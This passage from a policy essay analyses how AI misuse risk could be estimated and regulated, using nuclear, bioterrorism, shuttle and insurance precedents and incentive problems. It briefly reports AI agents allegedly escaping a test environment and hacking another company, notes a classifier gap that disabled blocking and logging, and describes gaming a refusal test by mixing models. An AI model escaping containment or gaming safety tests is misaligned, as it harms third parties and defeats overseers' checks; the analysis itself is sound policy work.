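The other two accidents were at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. If the world's five meltdowns were independent, the chance of seeing at least that many at the study's rate would be about 0.4%, and we could reject the estimate with some confidence. But if Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of seeing at least three accidents is about 8%, so the three could be bad luck.

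Counting Fukushima once is more reasonable for this test, because the meltdowns had a common cause. According to GAO (2012), the US Congress's audit office, the tsunami was higher than the plant's seawall and caused a long loss of power at several reactors. But counting Fukushima once would be misleading in an estimate of severity, because the people nearby faced releases from three reactors.

Neither comparison is a fair test of the study, which covered American designs of the 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor was a very different Soviet design, and operators have changed their plants a great deal since 1975. The American record excludes Chernobyl, but one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year (a 90% interval), so after half a century we still can't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was right.

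### Useful models with unreliable totals

The best argument for the Reactor Safety Study is that it found weaknesses regulators had neglected. It concluded that small leaks of cooling water, human error and disturbances in normal operation ("transients") were important sources of risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these risks.

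All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island six months later. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The regulator might have prevented the accident by acting on the study's ranking of risks, even though it could not trust the total.

Rankings can stay correct despite large errors because many errors affect every item in a similar way. If a model's accident probabilities are all ten times too low, the most likely accident still ranks first. But errors are often uneven. In Kansas, the reviewers thought that ignoring the links between events had probably put the sources of risk in the wrong order, and that earthquakes ranked much too high. A developer who ranks misuse scenarios should therefore check whether changing the doubtful inputs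 changes the order.

### Scoring near misses

The commission also learns from near-accidents through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979 after the Lewis group recommended analysing such events. Analysts use a risk model to estimate how likely a real failure at a plant was to lead to core damage. They count an event as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

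Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other works, and nothing worse happens. (The example and its figures are invented.) The analysts treat the outside power and the first generator as failed. They don't treat the second generator as certain to work, because its success may have been luck. If such generators fail 1 time in 50, and staff would have restored power too late half the time, the event scores

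1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100.

One more failure and some bad luck would have damaged the plant's reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for analyzing such events, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), includes guidance on determining how long equipment was out of service, whether several failures shared a cause, and whether staff could have recovered from the failures.

Adding up the scores and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate. If 400 reactor-years produce 20 events that score 1 in 1,000 and one that scores 1 in 10, the scores total 0.12, which is 0.0003 per reactor-year, or about one accident in 3,300 reactor-years. The regulator can make this estimate from 21 events without waiting for a meltdown. But one event contributes five sixths of the total, so analysts who disagree about its score could reach estimates that differ severalfold.

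The scores also depend on the kind of model that the near misses are supposed to test. If the model omits the effects of flooding, it will score a flooded pump room too low. Even so, comparing risk estimates with real events can expose a problem. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, used figures from a June 1982 commission report to show a gap between the risk in early plant studies and the risk that real events implied. It attributed the gap to immature models and a lack of data, and acknowledged that both have improved greatly since. AI developers could also score their own near misses if they had good enough models.

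### Optimism, dependence and omission

Optimistic inputs are the easiest errors to find, because a reviewer can compare each one with published data. The Kansas reviewers caught the 2.5% failure rate for respirators this way. A safety margin based on past errors can also correct, at least roughly, for a developer's habitual optimism.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is a harder error to find, because each individual failure rate may be correct. If two emergency generators each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each generator's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Adding a third generator in the same basement would help very little, because the same flood would probably disable it too.

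Anthropic's classifier gap was a failure of this kind, since one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. Multiplying a small chance of the blocking failing by a small chance of the logging failing would have made the gap look almost impossible.

Nuclear analysts sometimes account for dependence between errors by setting a minimum probability, or floor. In American reactor studies, it is good practice not to give the combined human errors in one accident a probability below about 1 in 100,000 without a specific justification. If three people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the same alarm, simple multiplication gives 1 in a billion. The floor raises that estimate by a factor of 10,000 to allow for causes that could affect all three, such as exhaustion, bad training or a faulty display. A regulator could apply a similar floor to the chance that several AI safeguards fail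 together.

Omissions are the hardest errors to correct because the model has no number for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools nearby. After Fukushima, the GAO found that American regulators still applied probabilistic risk assessment to natural hazards only "to a limited extent". More careful analysis of the pumps and valves could not have corrected either omission.

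Lewis and colleagues accepted that no such model can be complete, but asked analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions. Outsiders can help find omissions, as they did in Kansas when they persuaded the department to look beyond airborne virus. But according to the National Research Council, both Kansas assessments still excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, and deliberate acts make up all of the risk in a misuse estimate.

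## Can an attacker's choices be given a probability?

A valve in a nuclear reactor fails at the same rate whether or not anyone publishes an estimate of how often it will fail. But criminals can change their plans after reading an estimate, just as they can decide that one hospital's defences are too strong and attack a different hospital. Suppose Anthropic had known in February 2026 that its biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms, and had disclosed this in that month's Risk Report before fixing the fault. Attackers could have learned from the report that working for a contractor was a way around the classifiers.

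Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this makes reactor engineers' methods unreliable for deliberate attacks. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening. A more hesitant attacker might copy whichever plan the experts thought most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then come true even if they had drawn it at random.

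A defender can prevent both problems by keeping the ranking secret. It is much harder to hide the defences themselves, or to know everything the attacker knows.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this objection when it applied the reactor method to terrorism. In 2006 it ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by expected deaths from each. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the 17-stage event tree that the department's analysts built for the ranking. The first stage was how often a terrorist group would attempt an attack. Later stages covered the target, the agent, how the group would produce and transport it, and whether the authorities would stop the plot.

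The analysts treated every stage as a chance event, even where a terrorist would make a decision. Experts, most from a single research organisation, supplied thousands of probabilities. The three agents they thought terrorists were most likely to choose accounted for about 80% of the total.

The main objection in the National Research Council's 2008 review, *A Call for Change*, was that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions stayed the same when the reasons for those decisions changed. The reviewers wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In an invented example, terrorists have a 5% chance of choosing an agent that would kill 1,000 people, which adds 50 expected deaths per attack. If scientists then discovered that the agent would kill 10,000, the department's method would raise the 50 to 500. But if the discovery also led terrorists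 to choose this agent half the time, the right answer would be 5,000.

They also found more ordinary mistakes. The department had divided all its results by an undisclosed number so that the averages for the 28 agents added up to 1. As a result, a new detector that cut deaths from every agent by two thirds would not have changed any published figure. The department had also miscalculated how many attacks a group would carry out before someone stopped it. If each further attack had a 90% chance of success, the right answer was 10. The department's original formula gave 1.25, and its corrected formula gave 91.

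The reviewers recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had fixed these problems. The department replied that some of their criticisms, about the assessment's scope and how it presented results, went well beyond a review of methods. It promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates.

### The defence of fixed probabilities

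Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of such probabilities in a 2010 article that Brown and Cox quote at length. They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards. Intelligence analysts estimating the chance of an attack can consider what the terrorists know.

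The defence is right about probability in general. A detective can sensibly say that a gang has a 70% chance of choosing a particular hospital next, and she can change her estimate when the hospital improves its security. But the estimate becomes a problem when an official uses it to decide which hospital to protect, because that decision changes the probability.

Suppose a gang will attack one of two hospital networks this year, North or South. In the past it chose North 70% of the time. An attack on either network has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack would do $100 million of damage. The government can afford to cut the chance of success either to 10% at one network or to 30% at both.

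| | Expected damage if the gang keeps its habits | Expected damage if it picks the weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $50 million | $50 million |
| Protect North only | $22 million | $50 million |
| Protect both | $30 million | $30 million |

An official who treats the 70% as fixed will protect North and expect to prevent $28 million of damage. If the gang moves to South instead, the protection prevents no damage. The official can choose well without a precise probability, because protecting North alone is the better choice only if the gang would move in fewer than about 29% of the cases where it would otherwise have attacked North.

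Attackers can also move between AI models. If one developer strengthens its safeguards and criminals switch to a rival's model, the first developer can truthfully report a lower misuse probability even though hospitals are no safer. A regulator would have to compare several developers' filings and usage records to notice the switch.

### What the attacker finds out

Even an attacker who never sees the defences may know more than the defender. In Brown and Cox's example, a terrorist has two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it worked. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the deaths from either one plan to 100,000 or both to 200,000.

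Suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work. He will then choose B 60% of the time and fall back on A the other 40%. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. If his research could change the odds only slightly, the obvious choice of defending only against B would be right. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker can find out, and can't learn this from an expert's probability of "attack B".

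Well-informed attackers can succeed more often even if they attempt fewer attacks, although Brown and Cox suggest that such attackers can be less dangerous. A terrorist who could test both plans would find 28% of the time that neither worked, and would presumably give up. The other 72% of the time he would attack and succeed, compared with 60% for a terrorist who did no research and always chose B. An AI model whose answers led criminals to drop bad plans could similarly reduce the number of attempts while increasing the harm.

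### Letting the attacker choose

Analysts can calculate the attacker's choice instead of asking experts for its probability. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three kinds of model that do this. The simplest keeps the event tree but assumes that a terrorist always chooses the option with the highest expected damage. Another uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and lets the damage from each attack vary at random.

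Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008) developed the third in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*. The government first invests in defences, for example by stockpiling a vaccine. The attacker sees the investments and attacks as effectively as possible, and the government then limits the damage with what it has bought. The model searches for the investments that minimise the damage from the attacker's best option. For the hospital networks, that means protecting both.

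These models assume that attackers want to cause as much damage as they can and are good at working out how. The National Research Council accepted this as a cautious assumption, because an attacker with different aims would do less damage. But if the gang rarely changes its habits, the cautious choice of protecting both networks leaves $8 million more expected damage than protecting North alone.

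These models are also of limited use for estimating the probability of misuse. The reviewers wanted to remove the stage that estimated how often terrorists attack, so the models could show which attack to expect but not how likely any attack was in a given year. The reviewers also recommended having people play the terrorists, as a fairly cheap way to discover plans that officials had overlooked, but this doesn't give a yearly rate of attack either.

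### Assuming the attempt

A developer can avoid predicting attackers' intentions by estimating the chance that an attempt would succeed. In the earlier hospital example, each attempt without AI had a 0.2% chance of closing the hospital. If a regulator will accept at most a 10% yearly chance of a closure, the limit is about 52 attempts a year. The regulator can then ask the police whether criminals try more often than that.

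Such an estimate still depends partly on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a good opportunity, so his attempts succeed more often than a hasty attacker's. In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance of success on nine days out of ten, and a 60% chance on the tenth, when the hospital is late with a security update. A criminal who attacks on a random day succeeds 10.5% of the time, and one who waits for a late update succeeds 60% of the time, so "the chance of success given an attempt" could mean either figure.

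The developer should therefore specify the attacker's skill, how much time they have, and how freely they can choose when to attack. Its testers also need to change tactics when an attempt fails, as real attackers do.

### Counting past attacks

Historical attack rates already include the effects of attackers' choices. If hundreds of gangs choose among thousands of hospitals, their decisions partly average out, and next year's total may be fairly predictable even though nobody knows which hospitals they will choose. Predictions from past rates work best when defences and criminals' tools change slowly, which has not been the case over the past two years.

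There is too little history to give rare attacks a reliable probability. One attack in 50 years is consistent with a yearly chance between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 11, even if that chance stayed constant throughout. Balicer, in *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, lists terrorists' intentions and the frequency of attacks among the inputs a numerical assessment needs, and contrasts them with the properties of targets and pathogens, for which some data exist.

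A large record can mislead too, as another of Brown and Cox's hypothetical examples shows.

| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with plan B. Plan A looks easier in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who has only that row will think plan A is four times as likely to succeed and will strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push everyone towards plan B, each group's success rate will roughly double. In a reply to Ezell and colleagues, Brown and Cox wrote that analysts' attempts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" in a case like this.

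A developer could make the same mistake by combining amateurs' and experts' jailbreak attempts in one success rate. Reporting a separate rate for each group would help, as long as the developer can tell who is an expert.

### How insurers cover terrorism

Insurers sell terrorism cover even though they have few attacks to learn from. RMS, which models catastrophes for insurers, notes that people often blame the American market's caution on this short record. Government support makes the short record less of a problem. A 2002 US law requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums. If the losses are large enough, the government pays most of the rest and may later recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

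In an invented example, an insurer's customers would claim $2 billion after a particular attack, and its analysts think the yearly probability is between 0.1% and 1%. The insurer would have to collect between $2 million and $20 million a year to cover its expected claims. If government support limits the insurer's share of the claims to $300 million, it would need only $300,000 to $3 million a year. The insurer knows no more about terrorists than before, but a mistake about the probability now costs it much less, and taxpayers carry most of the remaining risk.

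The US Treasury also asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this exercise, known as the data call. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane crashes and how soon the cloud service recovers. Insurers then work out the claims and how much they and the government would each pay. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

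Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

### Carpenter's proposal for AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, in which officials would write the scenarios and insurers would estimate the losses. The theory behind it comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). (This is not the Ezell who defended the bioterrorism assessment.) *Dark Speculation* argues that analysts can't assign probabilities to catastrophes nobody has thought of, and that people tend to imagine only disasters like those of the past. Writing new scenarios every year would address both problems, and might suggest precautions even if the loss estimates were poor.

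The proposal would help estimate severity more than probability, because the Treasury gives insurers a scenario and asks only what it would cost. Insurers are well placed to answer, since a week without cloud computing costs roughly the same whether or not the attackers used AI. Unlike the AI model's developer, they also don't earn money from the model. But insured losses are only part of the harm and would leave out many of the costs of a pandemic.

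Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could set off one another, which would make them much harder to price than one attack in Virginia. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to the least plausible catastrophes. It is hard to see how it would, because the insurers have to assume that the scenario happens, and someone else would still have to estimate how likely it is.

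### Which parts of a misuse estimate survive

The objection applies least to estimates of how severe a specified attack would be. An attacker's decisions affect which attack happens much more than how much damage it does. But attackers may pick the most damaging targets, so the average damage from past attacks could be too low an estimate.

A developer can still estimate an attack's chance of success if it defines the attacker and assumes an attempt. It can also estimate the number of attempts at common crimes over a year or so, when there are many criminals and recent data, but it would have to revise that estimate after a major change in safeguards. The National Research Council thought that a single terrorist attack would change every probability in the 2006 assessment.

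For rare catastrophes, the weakest part of a misuse estimate is the chance that anyone tries to cause one. In its August 2026 estimate for novel weapons, Anthropic multiplied ranges for the chances of an attempt, of success, and of eventual use or release. The chance of an attempt depends mainly on people's decisions, and so does much of the chance of use. Even if laboratory tests could establish the chance of success exactly, the high end of the estimate would still be 40 times the low end, down from 400 times.

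Anthropic could reasonably publish its ranges for attempts and use as assumptions, and show how the total changes as those assumptions vary. A single number in place of the ranges would be much harder to justify, no matter how many experts agreed on it.

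## Why would a developer understate its estimate, and what could correct that?

Anthropic's inputs for novel weapons allow totals that differ by a factor of 400, and a developer that prefers the low end can often reach it without lying. Suppose releasing a new model is worth $1 billion to its developer, but a regulator will block the release if the estimated misuse probability is too high. (Examples in this section without a named source are invented.) The developer chooses which scenarios to model, whom to consult and when to stop testing, and it knows which results would help it win approval.

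### Low numbers without false statements

In the hospital example, the estimate with AI had five inputs besides cost: six criminal groups, 24 attempts per group, and success rates of 12.5%, 20% and 10% for the three stages of an attack. Together they gave a 30% chance of at least one shutdown a year. If the developer cuts each input by 30%, the expected number of shutdowns falls to 17% (0.7⁵) of its former value, and the chance of at least one falls to about 6%. Specialists often disagree by more than 30% about inputs such as the number of criminal groups, so a reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time might accept all five.

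A developer can also understate its estimate by leaving out scenarios. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a model. A developer could therefore argue that an attack based on textbook chemistry doesn't count, even if its model made the textbook far easier to use.

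The choice of experts can matter as much. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of specialists discussed the same step of a cyberattack, and their final estimates averaged 58% and 33%. A developer who knew the specialists' views beforehand could have obtained either figure by choosing whom to invite, even though every expert would have answered sincerely.

Developers have similar choices in testing. Anthropic's threshold in its weapon-planning trial was an uplift ratio of 2.8. If a model's true ratio were exactly 2.8, about half of all trials would give a lower ratio, so a developer that ran three trials would have an 88% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. The European code makes it harder to report only that result, because it requires developers to report all relevant test results. But a developer could still run a single weak trial, for example by giving participants too little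 time to learn how to use the model.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

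The estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was. Feynman collected these opinions after the Challenger accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But the history of earlier rockets supports their estimate. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, and Feynman thought a careful programme might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1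 in 1,000.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also couldn't tell whether the exaggeration was aimed at people inside NASA or outside it. The difference matters for any remedy, because a penalty for lying won't deter a manager who believes the low estimate of risk.

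NASA had also relaxed its tests as problems appeared. It originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period being certified. After some turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at that same time, which removed the safety factor of two. NASA also came to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, although aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. Under NASA's definition, no engine had ever failed.

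Officials made a similar argument about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, one of which later caused the accident. Hot gas had burned a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this "a safety factor of three", even though the designers had not intended the seals to burn at all. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its red-teamers got a third of the way to a usable weapon plan and the developer reported the remaining two thirds as a safety margin.

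### When a high estimate is expensive

Anthropic has acknowledged that its own rules gave it a reason to understate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, explains that under the company's old scaling policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, and it gave this as one of its reasons for revising the policy in February 2026.

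Anthropic's old policy created another incentive to understate risk, according to Williams and Freund. An exception let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause but relied on this exception, they argue, it would have been tempted to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

The revision also raised the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, the first threshold was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had promised that once a model reached it, it would make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable. The new policy's only threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case. The revision also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations, without explanation.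 Williams and Freund don't accuse Anthropic of making these changes to obtain lower ratings, and they note that it kept its existing safeguards.

None of this shows that Anthropic suppressed a particular finding. The German banks are better evidence of how far an incentive can move an estimate, since their figures for the same borrower were 22–29% lower when those figures affected how much capital the banks had to hold. A shift of that size in one input would hardly be noticeable in a misuse estimate, but similar shifts in every input could change the estimate a lot.

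Anthropic responded to the problem by attaching fewer consequences to a bad result. It can now publicly report that a risk is unacceptable and still release the model, which should make it easier to be candid. A regulator can't fully copy this solution, because it wants the estimate in order to act on it. A developer has more reason to understate its estimate when a high one could lead to serious consequences.

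### Reasons to overstate

Some developers may have reasons to overstate their estimates. People might blame a safety team for a catastrophe it called unlikely, but probably not for warning of one that never happened. Claiming that a model is dangerous can also work as advertising, since it implies that the model is powerful.

Strict rules can help a large company against smaller ones. If each developer had to spend $20 million a year on risk assessment, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company might gain from convincing legislators that AI is very risky. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly's analysis, but a company that sincerely worried about catastrophes would have done the same. The law also places its heaviest duties only on large developers, which weakens the commercial motive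 in this case.

A developer can also lower its reported marginal risk by overstating the risk from rivals' models. Suppose its model raises the yearly chance of a hospital attack to 30%, and rivals' models had already raised it to 26%. If the developer claims they had raised it to 29%, its reported marginal risk falls from four percentage points to one. Before correcting a figure, a regulator should therefore ask whether the company would benefit from overstating or understating it. Banks have done both, overstating their risk when capital was plentiful and understating it when capital was scarce.

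### Why a proper scoring rule fails here

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor planning a ceremony. She will hold it in the park if the chance of rain is low enough and rent a banquet hall if it isn't. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. He will exaggerate the chance of rain unless he values the score more than the family's business.

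An AI developer has much more at stake. Suppose it believes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but reports 0.1% to get permission for the $1 billion release. Under the quadratic rule, the one behind the Brier score, its expected penalty rises by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

To make the expected penalty equal to the $1 billion gain, the regulator would have to multiply the score by about $12 trillion. The logarithmic rule is harsher on people who give a low probability to something that then happens. Its penalty is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to the actual outcome. The expected cost of the same understatement is

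0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0141,

so the regulator would have to multiply the score by about $71 billion.

| | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier needed | $12.3 trillion | $71 billion |
| Honest developer pays if the catastrophe happens | $12.1 trillion | $327 billion |
| Dishonest developer pays on top of that | $221 billion | $164 billion |
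| Dishonest developer saves if nothing happens | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

Few companies could pay even the $327 billion that a developer owes for an honest forecast. In the 99 cases out of 100 where nothing happens, a developer that understated its risk pays less than an honest one.

The multiplier must be even larger if the developer needs only a small reduction. Suppose the regulator's limit is 0.5% and the developer believes the probability is 1%. To deter it from reporting 0.5%, the logarithmic rule would need a multiplier of about $514 billion and the quadratic rule $40 trillion. As the developer's true belief gets closer to the limit, the penalty for reporting the limit instead shrinks towards zero, but the $1 billion gain stays the same.

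Replacing money with another prize doesn't help. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) considers forecasters who compete to be selected, so it doesn't need to assume anything about their attitude to financial risk. But if a developer's chance of winning a prize were equal to 1 minus its Brier score, reporting an honest estimate of 1% instead of 0.1% would improve that chance by only 0.0081 percentage points.

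Boutilier proposes cancelling the forecaster's interest in the decision. The mayor could pay the forecaster whatever his family loses when she chooses the park, and even a small scoring reward would then keep him honest. To do the same, an AI regulator would have to pay the developer $1 billion each time it blocked a model, or charge $1 billion for each release. Taxpayers would object to the payment, and the charge would leave the developer with no profit from building a safe model.

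The regulator would also have to know how much the developer gains from release. Boutilier shows that honesty is not guaranteed when the forecaster's interest is uncertain, but that limiting this uncertainty also limits the possible misreporting. If the regulator offset $1 billion but the release was worth $1.2 billion, the regulator would still need a logarithmic multiplier of about $14 billion to counter the remaining $200 million.

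If the regulator blocks the model, nobody learns whether its release would have caused a catastrophe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when forecasts determine decisions, a proper scoring rule can't strictly reward accuracy about actions that nobody took. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines a related conflict in AI agents, whose reports are scored against outcomes but also affect whether they get approval to act.

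Scoring rules remain useful for forecasts that don't decide a release. Suppose a developer would gain $100,000 in good publicity by forecasting a 20% chance that a jailbreak will become public this month when it believes the chance is 30%. Understating the risk raises its expected quadratic penalty by 0.01, so a multiplier of $10 million would cancel the gain. The company could pay penalties on that scale, and its forecasts could be scored every month.

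### Licences tied to test results

A regulator could also reward good test results instead of good forecasts. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers pay a fee for a licence whose value depends on the evidence about their models. The fee has to be high enough that a developer with an unsafe model expects to lose money, but low enough that one with a safe model expects to profit.

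Suppose the fee is $10 million and a licence is worth $40 million to a developer whose model passes the test. Unsafe models pass 20% of the time and safe ones 90%. Whatever the developers estimate the risk to be, the developer of an unsafe model doesn't apply, because it can expect only $8 million from the licence, which is less than the fee. The developer of a safe model can expect $36 million, so it applies.

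The same test would be useless for the hypothetical release, which is worth $1 billion. The developer of an unsafe model could pay the $10 million fee and expect to receive $200 million on average. The regulator would have to raise the fee above $200 million or design a test that unsafe models pass less than 1% of the time, and it couldn't allow repeated attempts.

Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant developers only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is non-compliant. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90% of dangerous biological requests and at least 90% of dangerous cyber requests. One model refuses 100% of the biological requests and 84% of the cyber requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer can pass without improving either model by sending each request to one of them at random, because the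 mixture will refuse 92% of each kind.

The method works only where the test provides evidence of the harm or of something closely connected to it. It could deter a developer whose model often answers dangerous questions, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether the yearly chance of an epidemic was 1% or 0.1%.

### Liability

If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would have a reason to find out the true probability, regardless of what it wrote in its filing. This could work fairly well for moderate harms. The average successful hospital attack costs $29 million, which a large developer can afford, although the hospital would have to prove that the model contributed.

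Catastrophes are different because the harm can exceed everything the company owns. At GovAI's valuation of deaths, an epidemic killing 1.4 million people would do about $12 trillion of harm. A developer liable for the full amount would lose money on average from a release that earned it $1 billion if the chance of an epidemic was above about 1 in 12,000. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected payment doesn't reach $1 billion until the chance is 1 in 500, a risk more than twenty times as large. For a company worth $5 billion, the release would be profitable on average at any risk below 20%.

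These limits assume the victims always win in court. If they win only one case in ten, perhaps because nobody can show which model the attacker used, the $500 billion company's limit rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50.

Liability could also make the filed estimate worse. A memo that puts the risk at 1% would be excellent evidence for the victims' lawyers, so a company might investigate carefully but write down as little as possible. A legislature could prevent courts from using the filing as proof of fault, but that would deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

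California had a chance to test some of this, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state weakened SB 53 and dropped liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI over an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law in its caption and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he had singled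 it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

The case concerns the models' behaviour rather than misuse by criminals, and the court has not decided it. But granting the request for profits would reduce the developer's gain, which a scoring rule has to outweigh. This remedy would work best if developers expected it before filing their estimates.

### Insurance and prediction markets

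An insurer that covers a developer has to make its own estimate, and loses money if that estimate is too low. For $1 billion of cover, it would need to charge about $10 million a year if it put the chance of a claim at 1%, and about $1 million if it put the chance at 0.1%. The regulator could compare the insurer's price with the estimate the developer filed.

The developer would still choose the insurer, though, and the cheapest one may be the most optimistic. A $10 million premium would also do little to discourage a release worth $1 billion. And an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage has no financial reason to consider whether an epidemic would do $10 billion or $10 trillion of damage. Terrorism insurance in the United States has the same limitation because the government covers much of the largest losses, so insurers' prices are a better guide to moderate claims than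 to the total harm.

Prediction markets would let anyone bet against the developer. A contract might pay $1 if an AI-assisted attack kills more than 50 people by the end of the year, so a price of one cent would suggest a probability of about 1%. Traders with inside knowledge or a better model could profit by correcting the price.

Keeping the price wrong is cheap when the event is rare. Suppose the true chance is 1% and the developer wants the price to stay at 0.1 cents. If other traders try to buy $1 million of contracts at that price, the developer has to sell them a billion contracts and set aside $1 billion in case the event happens. On average it loses $9 million, which is less than 1% of its gain from the release.

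A price that is too high can also persist. If the price is one cent and the true chance is 0.1%, a trader who sells a contract ties up 99 cents for a year to earn an average of 0.9 cents, which might be less than a savings account would pay.

Some forecasters can change the outcome after they make their forecast, a problem that Boutilier mentions and Shi and colleagues have studied. A criminal could buy contracts that pay out if an attack happens, then carry out the attack. Markets would be safer and more informative for questions like whether a particular safeguard will fail a public test by June, where researchers could soon compare prices with outcomes. Markets on AI catastrophes have no such record of outcomes, and a good record on ordinary questions would not show that a price of 0.1 cents on a catastrophe was accurate.

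### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

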